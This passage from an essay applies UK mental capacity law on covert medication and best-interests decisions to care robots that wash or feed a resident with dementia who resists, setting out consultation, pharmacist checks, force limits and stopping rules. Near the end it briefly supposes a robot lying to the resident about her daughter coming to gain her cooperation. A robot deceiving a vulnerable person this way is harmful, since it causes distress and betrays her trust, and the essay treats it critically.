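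For a resident whose capacity fluctuates, CQC asks the home to have a covert plan ready, use it only when she lacks capacity, and record which doses staff gave covertly and when. Under NICE guidance, the timing of new capacity assessments depends on the cause of the incapacity. Confusion from an infection may clear within days, so an assessment made during the infection can soon be out of date.

Margaret might take her tablet openly on Monday. On Tuesday she might refuse it with capacity and go without. On Wednesday, confused again, she might be given it in yoghurt. This apparent inconsistency comes from judging her capacity at the time of each decision. PrescQIPP recommends offering the medicine openly before each hidden dose, which gives staff a chance to notice if she has regained capacity. If she gives the same reason for refusing whenever she has capacity, the people deciding for her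 need to take that seriously as evidence of her wishes.

### Refusing the robot

In the resistance case, a robot starts to wash Margaret and she pulls her arm away. The water may be cold, her shoulder may hurt, she may not want a wash, or she may object to the robot. If a carer she liked came in five minutes later with a warm flannel, she might hold out her arm. In that case, the robot would be wrong to log that she had refused a wash.

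Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2025), in *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals*, drew on 71 sources and 15 interviews to explain when people with dementia accept personal care. They concluded that people are more likely to accept it when they trust the caregiver and feel safe. Useful strategies include treating pain first, offering a strip wash instead of a shower, stopping when asked, coming back later and changing the caregiver. A robot could keep the water warm, work slowly, play music and stop on request, but it is much less clear that a person with dementia could come to trust it. The synthesis cannot settle that question, because its sources were mostly about human caregivers and Backhouse and colleagues rated only six of them high for rigour.

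Recent research on robots does not settle the question either. People with dementia often seem comfortable with a robot that keeps its distance. In *Exploring robot-led activities*, 16 of 17 people with dementia reported no discomfort during a robot-led breathing exercise, and 15 of 17 reported none during robot-led singing. In *Healthcare professionals' experiences with the SARA robot in long-term care*, staff reported that many residents readily accepted the robot and some rejected it.

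People with dementia are best placed to say whether a robot's touch is acceptable, but trials usually leave them out. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot guide 24 people aged 68 to 88 along a ten-metre path. The participants generally accepted the touch and reported more trust and comfort when they held the robot's wrist or rested a forearm on its arm than when they walked without contact. They also showed slightly more physiological stress than before the robot appeared. But the study excluded anyone with cognitive impairment, an experimenter steered the robot by remote control, and the participants took hold of the robot themselves. Leven and colleagues also describe an earlier nursing-home trial in which only one of four residents chose to touch the robot. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) presents a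 robot that helps people with dementia manage their medicines, but its evaluation also relied on healthy adults and people involved in dementia care.

*Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* reports interviews in which people with dementia discussed technology to help them dress. They preferred human support, even though the technology might have made them more independent. According to research reviewed in *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults*, users in general accept robots more readily for household and organising tasks than for intimate care. However, *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* reports that people who need care object less than others do, so surveys of healthy adults may exaggerate the resistance.

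No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how people with dementia respond when a robot washes, dresses or lifts them. A care home therefore can't predict whether Margaret will object and has to find out from her.

### What "all practicable steps" would include

In the Mental Capacity Act, "all practicable steps" means steps to help a person make her own decision. If the robot frightens Margaret, taking it out of the room is one of those steps, because she can hardly weigh up whether to have a wash while she is watching its arm. An assessor who sees her beside the robot may mistake her fear for incapacity.

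The duty to look for another way of washing her comes from the fifth principle and, where force is involved, from section 6. If a carer could wash Margaret without a struggle, it is hard to see how force by a robot could be necessary. Before anyone allowed a robot to continue against her resistance, staff would need to take at least these steps:

1. Stop the robot, move it away and check for pain, cold, hunger, thirst or a missing hearing aid.
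2. Ask whether the wash has to happen today. This is the equivalent of stopping the medicine.
3. Explain the wash again in short sentences, and let her hold the flannel or do part of it herself.
4. Offer another kind of wash or another time of day.
5. Have a carer she knows offer the same care by hand, with the robot out of sight, on more than one day.
6. If she accepts the carer, either leave the robot out of her washing or reintroduce it gradually with the carer present. The stakeholders in *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* thought a gradual, personal introduction crucial, and favoured starting early in the illness.

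The fifth step is the most informative. If Margaret lets the carer wash her, she was refusing the robot, and there is no case for the robot to use force. If she refuses everyone, she probably objects to being washed, although a bad morning with the robot may have put her off being washed by anyone. Some people whom Backhouse and colleagues interviewed warned that pressure might work once and erode trust afterwards. It would therefore be better to record how Margaret responds to a human carer before a robot first touches her. Conversely, a resident who hates a stranger helping her on the toilet may prefer a robot, which would then be the less restrictive choice.

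Someone also has to decide when the alternatives have run out. The robot can count its attempts, but it can't tell whether anyone made a serious effort with the fifth step. Its supplier has a commercial interest in the decision, and so may a home that bought it to save on staff. A carer who has washed Margaret by hand is better placed to judge, since *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* found that knowing the person was central to managing refusals. But CQC does not let anyone decide alone to hide a medicine, and it would be odd to let one person authorise force. The carer could make the case to a nurse and Margaret's daughter, and they would have to review the decision whenever Margaret's health or the staff changed.

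### When no human carer is available

If Margaret refuses an ordinary wash, the robot should wait. It is harder to decide what the robot should do when she has soiled herself at night and nobody else is free. Homes are buying robots partly because they are short of staff, and Leven and colleagues cite a forecast that Germany will lack 352,000 caregivers in 2034. Unfinished care also does harm, and *What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance* gives urine burns as an example. An operator could argue that a human carer is not a practicable alternative when the home has none available, and that a robot which always stops when a resident refuses would leave residents lying in wet beds.

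The strength of this argument depends on why nobody is free. If the only night carer is helping a man who has fallen, the shortage is a real emergency. The robot can call her, keep Margaret warm and wait. If serious harm is close, the minimum necessary cleaning might be justified, provided a carer can see Margaret by video and the conditions of section 6 are met. If nobody is free on most nights, the home has chosen that level of staffing and had time to arrange cover. Using force to make up for too few staff is uncomfortably close to the restraint for convenience that the Code rules out.

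Homes can avoid most of this by keeping a carer in the room. *The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain* describes a trial in which caregivers used machines for lifting, repositioning, feeding and toileting, so a person was there to take over. In *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care* (Harmsen, Adam and colleagues, 2026), care staff in the Netherlands also wanted an emergency shut-off, because they expected that a new machine might provoke some residents to attack it. A home that still plans to let a robot wash residents with no carer present should state in each care plan whom the robot will call if the resident resists, and how long help may take to arrive.

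## The documented best-interests decision

If the alternatives fail and Margaret cannot decide about her tablet, other people have to decide for her. In England they meet to do this and write down their decision and reasons, so that relatives, inspectors or a court can check them later.

### Who calls the meeting and who attends

The care home usually starts the process, because its staff see the refusals. CQC notes that relatives can also ask the GP practice about hiding a medicine. The prescriber then leads the decision, according to *Giving medicines covertly* (2019), a quick guide by NICE and the Social Care Institute for Excellence.

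In *Covert Administration of Medication (Adult)* (2024), guidance from NHS Bedfordshire, Luton and Milton Keynes Integrated Care Board, which plans local NHS services, the best-interests meeting is the third of seven steps. It comes after a medication review and a capacity assessment, and before the management plan, the prescriber's written authorisation, record-keeping and regular reviews. The care home can hold the meeting remotely if it keeps clear records of who took part and what they agreed.

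The people who attend know different things:

- Care staff know how and when Margaret refuses, and what she likes to eat.
- The prescriber knows what the medicine does for her and what would probably happen without it.
- The pharmacist knows whether staff can safely put it in food. If the pharmacist can't attend, the others need this advice before they decide.
- A relative or friend can describe what mattered to her before she had dementia. If she has no relatives, friends or attorney to support her, an independent mental capacity advocate gives an outside view of her interests.
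- If she appointed an attorney for health and welfare, NICE expects the attorney to be there too.

### The section 4 checklist

Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act applies to anyone who makes a decision for a person who lacks capacity, whether about medication or washing. The Court of Appeal held in 2026 that all treatment decisions for such adults need a best-interests analysis, according to New Law Journal's *Court of Appeal rules on clinical decisions & mental capacity* (2026). A doctor therefore needs to do this analysis even when the decision looks purely medical.

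Theis (2026), in *Cwm Taf Morgannwg University Health Board v RW & Anor*, quotes the first seven subsections, which contain the checklist. Applied to Margaret, they require the person deciding to do the following:

1. Avoid deciding merely because of her age, her appearance, her condition or how she behaves. "She's 84 and has dementia, so she won't mind" is not a reason.
2. Consider all the relevant circumstances.
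3. Consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when. If an infection has made her confused and she can safely miss a few doses, the decision can wait.
4. Let her take part as fully as is reasonably practicable, and help her to do so.
5. If the treatment keeps her alive, avoid being motivated by a wish to bring about her death.
6. Consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, along with her beliefs, her values and anything else she would probably have considered.
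7. Take into account the views of anyone she named, her carers, people interested in her welfare, and any attorney or deputy, where it is practicable and appropriate to consult them.

The fourth step fits covert medication badly. Staff can't discuss with Margaret a plan to hide her tablet and then carry it out without her knowing. They can ask what she thinks of the tablet, whether seizures frighten her and which foods she enjoys. The last question is uncomfortable, since they may use her answer to choose the hiding place. Physical care doesn't have this problem, because it happens in front of her. She can choose the flannel, the time and who washes her, so a home that leaves her out of a decision about washing has much less excuse.

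### Weighing what she wanted and what she wants now

Section 4 does not rank these factors. Margaret's turned head counts as a present feeling even though she lacks capacity, so the people deciding need a reason for overriding it. They also have to find out what she thought before she lost capacity. If she took her epilepsy tablets for thirty years because she dreaded seizures, her past wishes support giving them. If she twice stopped taking them because they made her feel drugged, her refusal today continues a view she held when she could decide, and it deserves far more weight.

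According to the Bedfordshire board, the decision should reflect what the person would have wanted if she had capacity. This goes a little further than the Act, which requires the decision-maker to consider her wishes but does not make them decisive. The board's standard is a useful corrective when everyone at the meeting is tired of arguing with her.

Evidence of past wishes can be poor. In the case Theis decided, a hospital doctor relied on a care home document about a resident known as RW. According to the document, RW had said while he could still communicate that he did not want resuscitation and wished to die peacefully. It was dated June 2025, by which time, according to his attorney, he could not express thoughts of that complexity. The attorney also said the care home had confirmed writing it for an annual review. The judge said only that the hospital's reliance on it might need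 further consideration. A record for covert medication should therefore state who heard the person express a wish, when, and in roughly what words, because a general entry such as "would want to stay well" is true of almost everyone.

### When nobody asks the attorney

RW was 72 and had advanced dementia. He had no family, but in 2020 he had appointed a solicitor, Meinir Evans, as his attorney for health and welfare. After a seizure on 24 December 2025 he went into a Welsh hospital, where staff noted five days later that Evans was the person to contact. In early January he pulled out a feeding tube, and the doctors moved to comfort care without contacting Evans. She heard about the change from the care home on 12 January, went to the ward the next day, and applied to the court on 14 January.

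Theis found section 4(7), the consultation step, "clear in its terms". The health board had a duty to contact Evans, both for her own views and for what she knew of RW's wishes. The board admitted it had acted unlawfully. RW had returned to his care home on 23 January and died there four days later, and the judge did not decide whether she could still make a formal declaration. She ordered the board to pay Evans's costs, which is unusual in welfare cases, because court proceedings had been needed to change RW's care. She refused to award costs on the more generous indemnity basis because the board had accepted responsibility early.

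The hospital records also show how easily people can misread a refusal. On 10 January, nurses who tried to feed RW recorded that he was clamping his mouth shut. His attorney's barrister, Arianna Kelly, argued that people who knew him could have explained that he needed a slow, patient approach. He ate on 20 and 21 January. The judge made no finding about whether he would have eaten sooner with that approach, and the coroner was already investigating his death.

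This dispute was about end-of-life care, and the court heard little argument about the breach because the board admitted it. But staff have the same duty to consult an attorney when they want to hide a tablet. Kitzinger (2026), in *Consultation with Health and Welfare Attorneys/Deputies*, describes it as "yet another case" in which doctors ignored an attorney. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Attorneys, failures to consult and consequences* also says such failures are not uncommon, and that this case was unusual because the attorney was a very experienced solicitor. A daughter with the same power but no legal training might not have known that she could go to court.

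### Who decides, and why nobody decides alone

The prescriber is normally responsible for the final decision to hide a medicine. In Scotland, the practitioner with primary responsibility for the person's treatment decides after consulting others, according to an article published by Medical Protection, which supports doctors in legal difficulty.

If an attorney has authority over the decision, the attorney makes it instead of the prescriber. PrescQIPP tells staff to report an attorney who seems not to be acting in the person's best interests to the Office of the Public Guardian, which supervises attorneys. The Bedfordshire board lets professionals assume that no power of attorney exists if the attorney does not produce the document. That may be reasonable when a relative makes a vague claim, but Evans said she spent much of a day trying to get RW's hospital to accept her power of attorney.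 A home can avoid this by asking for the document when a resident moves in.

PrescQIPP and the Bedfordshire board both insist that nobody may decide alone to give medication covertly. One person can still be responsible for the decision. The prescriber must hear from the others involved before deciding, and then answer for the decision. A prescriber who acted alone might never learn that Margaret takes the tablet happily from the night carer. If the meeting decided as a body and nobody was responsible, each member could later say that the others had been in favour.

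Kelly argued in RW's case that consultation is not "merely about informing others about a decision that has already been taken", but a meeting can easily become that. The GP may arrive with the form half filled in, and the daughter may believe she can only choose whether to sign. The requirement to hold a meeting comes from guidance, whereas the Act requires consultation only where it is practicable and appropriate, so a decision made without a meeting is not automatically unlawful. It is much harder to defend, though, especially when the Bedfordshire board tells staff always to remember the "potentially abusive nature of this process".

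A decision about a robot's care could involve several people and still be made by only one of them. If a supplier provides a template for continuing care when a resident resists, and a manager signs it for every resident, nobody who knows Margaret has considered her case. The robot's log of her refusals would be useful evidence at a best-interests meeting, as her medicine chart is, but someone who was present when she refused would need to explain it.

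### One decision for each medicine

PrescQIPP requires separate documentation for each medicine and rejects instructions such as "give all medicines covertly" or "just mix with food". The reasons for hiding Margaret's epilepsy tablet do not justify hiding a statin she could do without. One medicine may also be available as a tasteless liquid, while another is dangerous to crush.

Deciding on each medicine separately also keeps the doses separate. NHS Grampian's *Policy For The Covert Administration Of Medication In Adults* (2024), which covers part of north-east Scotland, strongly discourages mixing medicines together. A mixture is harder to disguise, the drugs may interact, and if the patient leaves some of it, nobody can tell how much of each drug she has taken.

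The rule is harder to apply to new prescriptions. NHS Grampian requires prescribers to add each new medicine to the existing covert plan, and someone has to discuss it with a pharmacist. The Bedfordshire board suggests that the original meeting should consider emergency treatments in advance, such as antibiotics, or lorazepam for distressed behaviour. This makes sense for antibiotics, because an infection on a Saturday night can't wait until five people can meet. Lorazepam is more worrying because it is a sedative, and whether Margaret would benefit depends on why she is distressed, which the meeting can't know beforehand. An advance decision about it comes close to the blanket permission the rule is meant to prevent.

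### The management plan and the record of each dose

NICE lists four usual parts of a management plan: a medication review by the GP, a pharmacist's review of how to give the medicine safely, a clear record of the meeting's decision, and a plan for regular review. The quick guide adds the training that staff need and a way of making sure that nobody else eats the medicated food. NHS Grampian also wants the care plan to include the benefit to the patient, her likes and dislikes, and any religious, cultural or medical limits on what she eats. A carer working from all this should be able to find:

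- the medicine, the dose, and why Margaret needs it
- who took part in the decision, and where to find the capacity assessment
- the pharmacist's written instructions for that medicine
- the food or drink to use, in the smallest possible amount
- which staff may give it, and who stays with her until she has finished
- how to keep it away from other residents
- the date of the next review

Staff then record every dose. In Grampian they use a code each time they hide the medicine, and a dose without the code counts as one the patient accepted openly. If Margaret had knowingly taken the tablet on nine of the last fourteen days, the case for hiding it would be much weaker, but staff could not see that pattern in a chart that showed only "given".

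Neither the Scottish pathway form nor Grampian's version of it has a box for what to do if she refuses the food itself. The Bedfordshire board recognises the danger, since a bitter drug can put a person off her meals, and advises staff to consult a dietician if they are concerned. It also regards stopping the medicine as the least restrictive option to consider, particularly where there is a risk that she will refuse food or drink. A plan for Margaret's yoghurt could deal with a refusal like this:

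1. Stop offering the yoghurt, and don't try to get the rest into her with another food.
2. Take it away and dispose of it where no other resident can reach it.
3. Give her an ordinary breakfast, so that refusing the medicine doesn't cost her a meal.
4. Record roughly how much she ate. Don't prepare a second dose unless the prescriber or pharmacist has said that staff may, because she may have swallowed half of the first.
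5. Call the prescriber after the number of missed doses that the plan specifies.

She may also ask what is in the yoghurt. A carer who answers "nothing" has gone from keeping silent to lying, which the meeting may never have discussed. Unless the plan includes an answer, the carer has only a few seconds to decide alone what to say. If a feeding robot can speak, somebody has to write its answer beforehand, probably a software developer who has never heard of Margaret. The meeting should therefore approve the wording, or it might decide that the robot should stay silent and call a carer.

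### The Scottish pathway

England has no single national form for these decisions. The Bedfordshire board uses separate forms for the capacity assessment, the best-interests decision, the pharmacist's instructions and the review. NHS Shropshire, Telford and Wrekin's *Covert Administration of Medicines Checklist* (2024) relies partly on yes-or-no boxes, which can record whether staff agreed a review date but not why they thought the medicine was necessary.

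Scotland has a national model, the *Covert medication care pathway* from the Mental Welfare Commission, which safeguards the rights of people with mental illness, dementia and learning disabilities. On one form, the practitioner names each medicine, explains why the treatment is necessary, and lists the alternatives and why they were rejected. The form also records the capacity assessment, the expected benefit of each medicine and how it will be given, whether covert medication is the least restrictive way to treat the person, their past and present views, everyone who took part, and the first review date. Only the name, benefit and method are recorded separately for each medicine, so a practitioner could still give one thin justification for four drugs.

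Part of the form reflects Scottish law. Under the Adults with Incapacity (Scotland) Act 2000, a doctor must first sign a certificate of incapacity, which normally lasts up to a year and in some circumstances up to three. English law requires no such certificate for a care home resident. In Scotland, if a welfare attorney or guardian has power to consent, staff may hide the medicine only with that person's consent, unless obtaining it is impracticable.

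The form also has a box for disagreement. If anyone involved objects, staff must tell them of their right to challenge the treatment and record the date they did so. The challenge goes to the sheriff, a local judge, according to NHS Grampian. This box is worth copying, because staff in England can easily record "all agreed" when a relative has only stopped arguing. The English checklist is better on recovery, because section 4 explicitly includes considering whether the person may regain capacity, and the Scottish form has no box for this.

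Local copies can also leave things out. Grampian's policy requires staff to take account of past and present wishes, but its form has space only for the patient's "present views". This omission matters because a patient who can no longer explain herself may have expressed her clearest views ten years ago.

*Publications*, the Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland's online list, dates the current guide to May 2022 and the pathway forms to February 2017. It also lists separate May 2025 guides on assistive technology and on restraint. A Scottish care home that wanted to use a washing robot on a resident who resists would need to read all three guides together.

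### Two records for Margaret

Suppose Margaret also has an underactive thyroid and has started to spit out her levothyroxine, which replaces the missing hormone. Right Decisions' *Administration of covert medication and in dysphagia*, guidance from the Scottish health service, gives thyroxine as an example of a medicine that may be needed for continuing treatment. Missing her tablets for weeks could leave her exhausted and more confused, but missing one does little harm, so the home has time to hold a proper meeting.

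She is also incontinent at night, and the skin at the base of her spine has broken. Staff have treated her pain, tried waiting, and sent carers she knows, but she usually fights the cleaning. Cleaning her by hand takes two carers, one to hold her hands and one to wipe. The home has a robot that wipes with a soft pad, so one carer can sit beside her, talk to her and move her hand aside if necessary. She pushes the robot away too. In this invented case, the home has a reasonable argument that the robot reduces restraint, but it still has to make that argument in a separate record.

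| Field | Levothyroxine in yoghurt | Robot-assisted washing |
|---|---|---|
| What the decision covers | Levothyroxine, one stated dose each morning | Cleaning soiled skin around the wound; no hair-washing, dressing or lifting |
| Why she needs it | Without it she will become slower and more confused over weeks | Urine and faeces on broken skin can cause infection |
| Alternatives | Open offers, a liquid, another time of day, stopping it | Pain relief, waiting, a familiar carer, two carers by hand |
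| Capacity | An assessment for this tablet | A separate assessment for this wash, with a check each time |
| Her views | Took it willingly for twenty years; now spits it out | Always private about her body; pushes away the machine and most carers |
| Who took part | GP, senior carer, pharmacist, daughter | Wound nurse, carers who wash her, daughter, someone who knows the machine |
| Who is responsible | GP | A named nurse |
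| Disagreement | None | Daughter objects to night use; staff told her how to challenge it |
| Method | Pharmacist's written instructions | Force limit: a wiping pressure set by the nurse; the machine never holds or blocks her |
| If she refuses | Remove the yoghurt, record what she ate, give her breakfast | Stopping signs: any push stops the machine; a cry of pain ends the wash |
| Who is present | A carer, until she has finished | A named carer beside her with a stop button, throughout |
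| Record each time | Open, hidden, refused or partly eaten | Each push, stop and restart, with the carer's reason |
| Next review | A date | A date |

A best-interests record for a care robot that overrides refusal can use the same fields as one for covert medication, including reasons, alternatives, capacity, views, participants, disagreement and review date, but the contents can't be carried over. The patient's daughter may be relieved that someone is hiding the levothyroxine but horrified by the robot, so the meeting can't infer her view of one from her agreement to the other.

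The permitted task serves the same purpose as a drug's name and dose, but it needs more precise wording. A dose ends when Margaret swallows it, but a wash can spread from the wound to her legs and then to her hair unless the record states where on her body the robot may work and when it must stop. In this case, it must stop when the skin is clean.

The record needs two force limits. The first is how hard the pad may press, which a nurse can set and check. The second is how hard the machine may push back against Margaret, which can't be worked out from a comfortable wiping pressure. In this record the second limit is zero, and only the carer moves her hand. If a home wanted a machine that held her arm, the best-interests meeting might not be the right place to decide. *Responding appropriately to the physical health needs of those with mental health* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026)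 describes a 2026 case about treating a patient's physical illness, in which the judge thought the hospital trust was right to go to court because of the level of restraint it proposed.

Stopping signs are the hardest field to write, because the home knew when it drew up this record that Margaret would push the machine away. If every push ended the wash, the record would not authorise any care she resists. But a machine that ignored her pushes would also carry on when she pushed because her wrist was broken. Under the record above, every push stops the machine, and a carer who can see Margaret decides whether to restart it.

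Repeated stopping could turn a two-minute clean into ten minutes of distress, and a home might reasonably object to that. If the carer has to restart the machine several times, it is no longer sparing Margaret much, and two carers should finish by hand.

A form for covert medication hardly needs to say that a person must be present, because someone has to bring the yoghurt containing the medicine. NHS Grampian still requires staff to observe the patient throughout, to see that she takes the medicine and to protect other patients who might eat it. Under that rule, a carer would have to watch even if a feeding robot brought Margaret's levothyroxine. For washing, the record has to name the carer, because otherwise the home could leave Margaret alone with the machine and still comply with the record.

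Some of the levothyroxine record has no equivalent for a wash, which involves no crushed tablet for a pharmacist to approve, no unlicensed use for a prescriber to authorise in writing and no leftover dose for another resident to eat. The loss of the prescriber matters most, because a home can't hide a medicine without involving a GP or another prescriber, who usually works elsewhere, but it can decide how to wash a resident without consulting one. The nurse in the table would give the robot decision some of the same outside scrutiny only if she didn't work for the home, which section 4 doesn't require.

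### Why a general consent to "robot care" would fail

A care home might prefer to get one signature, on admission, agreeing to "robot care". Like "give all medicines covertly", that phrase is too broad. It would cover a robot bringing tea and a robot cleaning a wound while Margaret struggles. Without knowing the task, the person signing can't weigh its benefit, compare it with alternatives or judge how much force it justifies.

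It also matters who signs. Margaret's daughter can't consent for her unless Margaret or the court gave her that power, and even an attorney has to decide in Margaret's best interests. If Margaret signed while she had capacity, her signature would count as a written statement of her wishes under section 4, and the people at the meeting would have to take it seriously. It would not bind anyone to continue when she resists, and she may have signed with a robot that brings tea in mind, not one that overrides her refusal.

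Living contentedly in a home full of robots does not amount to consent. The Supreme Court's June 2026 judgment on deprivation of liberty defines "valid consent", but CQC (2026) told care providers that the definition does not apply when they decide whether someone consents to care and treatment.

The strongest objection to separate decisions is the paperwork. A home with forty residents and ten robot tasks would have four hundred decisions to document, and staff might start copying the answers. PrescQIPP already blames complex forms for some failures to assess capacity. But most residents will accept most tasks, and ordinary care planning is enough when they do. The home needs a full meeting only where it intends to continue against a refusal, and one decision can then cover a recurring task, just as a covert medication plan covers a medicine rather than each dose.

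The permission would need review when the robot changed, as well as when Margaret did. A software update that let the washing robot shampoo hair would be like a new prescription, and would require a new decision before the robot shampooed Margaret's hair against her resistance. An update that changed how hard the pad pressed would be more like a change of dose, and the nurse who set the old limit would have to check that limit again.

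## The pharmacist's check, and its equivalent for a robot

People at a best-interests meeting can agree that Margaret should have a medicine without knowing whether it will still work in yoghurt. That depends on how the manufacturer made it, which her daughter won't know and her GP may not. The CQC therefore tells care homes to always take pharmaceutical advice, and makes them responsible for keeping a hidden medicine safe and effective.

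### What the pharmacist checks

A tablet may have a coating that protects the drug from stomach acid, a structure that releases it slowly, or a layer that covers a bitter taste. Crushing it can destroy any of these, and opening a capsule can do similar damage. For each medicine, the pharmacist has to answer several questions:

- **Can staff crush the tablet or open the capsule?** If not, there may be a liquid or a tablet that dissolves.
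- **Which food or drink can it go in?** Some medicines stop working when staff mix them with the wrong one.
- **Does the change take the medicine outside its licence?**
- **Can this person swallow it in its new form, and will she tolerate the taste?**

Margaret's levothyroxine shows why the second question matters. People normally take it on an empty stomach, at least half an hour before breakfast, because food and calcium reduce how much the body absorbs. This makes yoghurt a poor place to hide it. A pharmacist might suggest a spoonful of something without milk, well before breakfast. If she will accept only yoghurt, the pharmacist might agree to it, provided she has it the same way every day and the GP uses blood tests to adjust the dose.

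A licence covers a medicine as the regulator assessed it, including how people are meant to take it, so crushing a tablet may make its use "off-licence". Off-licence use is lawful and common, but the manufacturer's evidence may no longer apply. CQC requires staff to tell the prescriber, who can then decide whether to accept responsibility for this use.

Hiding a medicine's taste can conflict with making it easy to swallow. A bitter powder needs more food to disguise it, so Margaret is less likely to finish it. A liquid medicine doesn't need crushing, but thin liquids can be dangerous for someone who chokes easily. CQC expects the care plan to record swallowing difficulties, whether the medicine tastes unpleasant, and the specialist advice behind the chosen method.

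Garratt, Dowling and Manias (2024), in *Medication administration in aged care facilities*, reviewed 128 studies and found that staff altered medicines to make residents take them as well as to help them swallow. They cite an earlier review in which altering medicines led to errors, harm and variable doses when staff did not give them correctly. If the pharmacist approved crushing one of Margaret's tablets into water, that approval does not cover hiding it in custard, though a home that already crushes her tablets openly, with her agreement, may see this as a small step.

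### A 24-hour tablet, crushed

CQC warns that crushing a tablet designed to release its drug over 24 hours might cause an overdose. An example with an invented drug and illustrative numbers shows how.

Margaret takes one 60 mg tablet every morning. It releases 2.5 mg an hour, and every six hours her body clears half of the drug it contains. After several days, release and clearance balance, and she has about 22 mg in her body at any time. If a carer crushes the tablet each morning, and her body absorbs the whole dose at once, the amounts look like this:

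| Time after the morning dose | Whole tablet | Crushed tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 22 mg | 64 mg |
| 6 hours | 22 mg | 32 mg |
| 12 hours | 22 mg | 16 mg |
| 18 hours | 22 mg | 8 mg |
| 24 hours, just before the next dose | 22 mg | 4 mg |

The first figure for the crushed tablet is 64 mg because 4 mg remains from the day before. Absorption takes time, so the true peak would be lower, but the pattern would be similar. Margaret has nearly three times the intended amount after breakfast and less than a fifth of the intended amount by the next morning. If this were an epilepsy drug, she might be drowsy and unsteady in the morning and have a seizure before dawn, while her chart showed the correct dose every day.

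The pharmacist would refuse to let staff crush this tablet. An ordinary quick-release version might be safe in food, but Margaret could need it three or four times a day instead of once. Staff would then have to deceive her each time, and the people at the meeting might reasonably decide that this was too much.

The pharmacist's advice can change the best-interests decision, so it needs to come first, as the Bedfordshire board recommends. The pathway in PrescQIPP's *Covert administration of medicines* (2020) instead puts the pharmacist's check after the decision.

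### A half-eaten bowl

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a carer stirs 100 mg of a drug into a bowl of porridge and Margaret eats half. If the powder was evenly mixed, she has had 50 mg. If most of it stayed near the top, she may have had 80 mg, and if most of it sank, perhaps 20 mg. The carer can't tell which by looking at the bowl. A second full dose would bring her total to between 120 and 180 mg.

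If the carer puts the same dose in a 15 g spoonful, Margaret will usually take all of it or none, and the carer will know which. This is why carers use as little food as possible. PrescQIPP also tells staff to give the medicine immediately after mixing it and never to leave it for the person to manage alone.

These rules also apply to a feeding robot that delivers an authorised hidden medicine. The pharmacist can still do the check, but would need to know how the robot serves food. A robot that waits for Margaret to finish chewing may hold the medicated spoonful for several minutes, which could matter for a drug that breaks down in food. If the robot parks its arm and leaves the bowl on the table, she has to manage the medicine alone. A robot could also weigh the bowl and record that she ate 150 g, but that gives the dose only if the powder was evenly mixed. The simplest instruction would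 be for a carer to give the medicated spoonful by hand and let the robot serve the rest of breakfast.

### What makes the check useful

In general terms, someone who understands the method but did not make the best-interests decision checks that the method is safe for this particular person, and can say no.

The pharmacist is only partly independent, because NICE wants a pharmacist at the meeting, where everyone may be keen to find a solution. But the pharmacist answers a narrower question than the prescriber, which protects the check. A pharmacist who thinks Margaret badly needs her epilepsy drug can still say this tablet must stay whole.

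The pharmacist's power to refuse is practical rather than legal. The Mental Capacity Act does not mention pharmacists, so a prescriber could overrule one. But if the pharmacist has refused, carers have no written instructions to follow, and a prescriber who told them to go ahead anyway would find it very hard to show that the method was in Margaret's best interests.

The check also has to be specific to Margaret. The leaflet describes the tablet as taken by the people the manufacturer intended it for, while the pharmacist considers what happens when an 84-year-old who has trouble swallowing takes it in custard alongside five other drugs. A robot needs the same kind of check, because a machine that is safe in general may not be safe for her.

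### Who could check a robot

A pharmacist knows how a drug behaves and can look up the patient's other medicines, age and kidney function. No single profession has the equivalent knowledge for a care robot, because different people know the robot and the patient.

| Checker | What they know | What they would check for Margaret |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-and-handling assessor | How to move people without injuring them or staff | Where the machine grips her, whether it loads a sore shoulder, and how she is left if a lift stops halfway |
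| Occupational therapist | How people manage daily tasks and which equipment suits them | Whether she can do part of the task herself, and whether she can see and follow what the arm is doing |
| Tissue-viability nurse, who specialises in skin and wounds | How much pressure and rubbing damaged or fragile skin can stand | Which areas the machine must avoid, and how hard and how long it may press elsewhere |
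| Device engineer | How the machine works and fails | Its real force and speed, how fast it stops, what it does when she pulls away, and whether the maker intended this use |

The nurse and the engineer would need to talk, because a force limit alone may not prevent harm. Suppose a washing pad presses with 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar, over 20 square centimetres, a pressure of 0.5 newtons per square centimetre. If the pad tilts until one square centimetre of its edge carries the load, the pressure there is 20 times higher, but the robot's force reading is the same. Like the crushed tablet, the pad delivers the permitted total in a harmful way.

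Speed matters because no machine stops instantly. An arm that moves at 10 centimetres a second and takes half a second to stop could travel up to 5 centimetres after Margaret flinches. At 2 centimetres a second, it would travel at most 1 centimetre. These figures are also illustrative, but an engineer could measure the real ones in an afternoon.

The hardest thing to check is what the robot does when Margaret pulls away. If it freezes, her wrist may be trapped between the pad and the bed rail. If it retreats, it may drag the pad across broken skin. If its motors go slack, its heavy arm may drop on her. The right response depends on where the robot's arm is and what it is holding, so the checkers should test this in several positions. They could use a colleague or a mannequin, and should not provoke Margaret into pulling away.

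The tissue-viability nurse could sign the check for a wash, using the engineer's measurements. The moving-and-handling assessor would be better for a lift. Either should be able to refuse to sign. An engineer from the supplier knows the machine best but has an interest in approving it, so the home should get the measurements from someone else, perhaps a hospital department that tests medical equipment.

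At present, this is far more work for homes than a phone call to a pharmacist. A pharmacist can answer quickly because manufacturers and reference books have already recorded what happens to many tablets when people crush them. Nobody appears to have compiled anything similar for care robots. But an engineer could measure each robot model once and share the results between homes, and the nurse would then decide what they mean for each resident who resists.

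A robot that misleads Margaret to gain her cooperation needs a different checker. If it falsely tells her that her daughter is coming, Margaret may wait by the window all afternoon. An engineer could not measure whether she would forget the lie in five minutes or be upset until bedtime, but a dementia specialist who knows her and did not propose the lie could judge it.

### What the safety standards cover

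The people checking a care robot would naturally start from a safety standard, as pharmacists start from a medicine's licence. Two international standards look relevant, but neither covers a machine that washes someone who resists.

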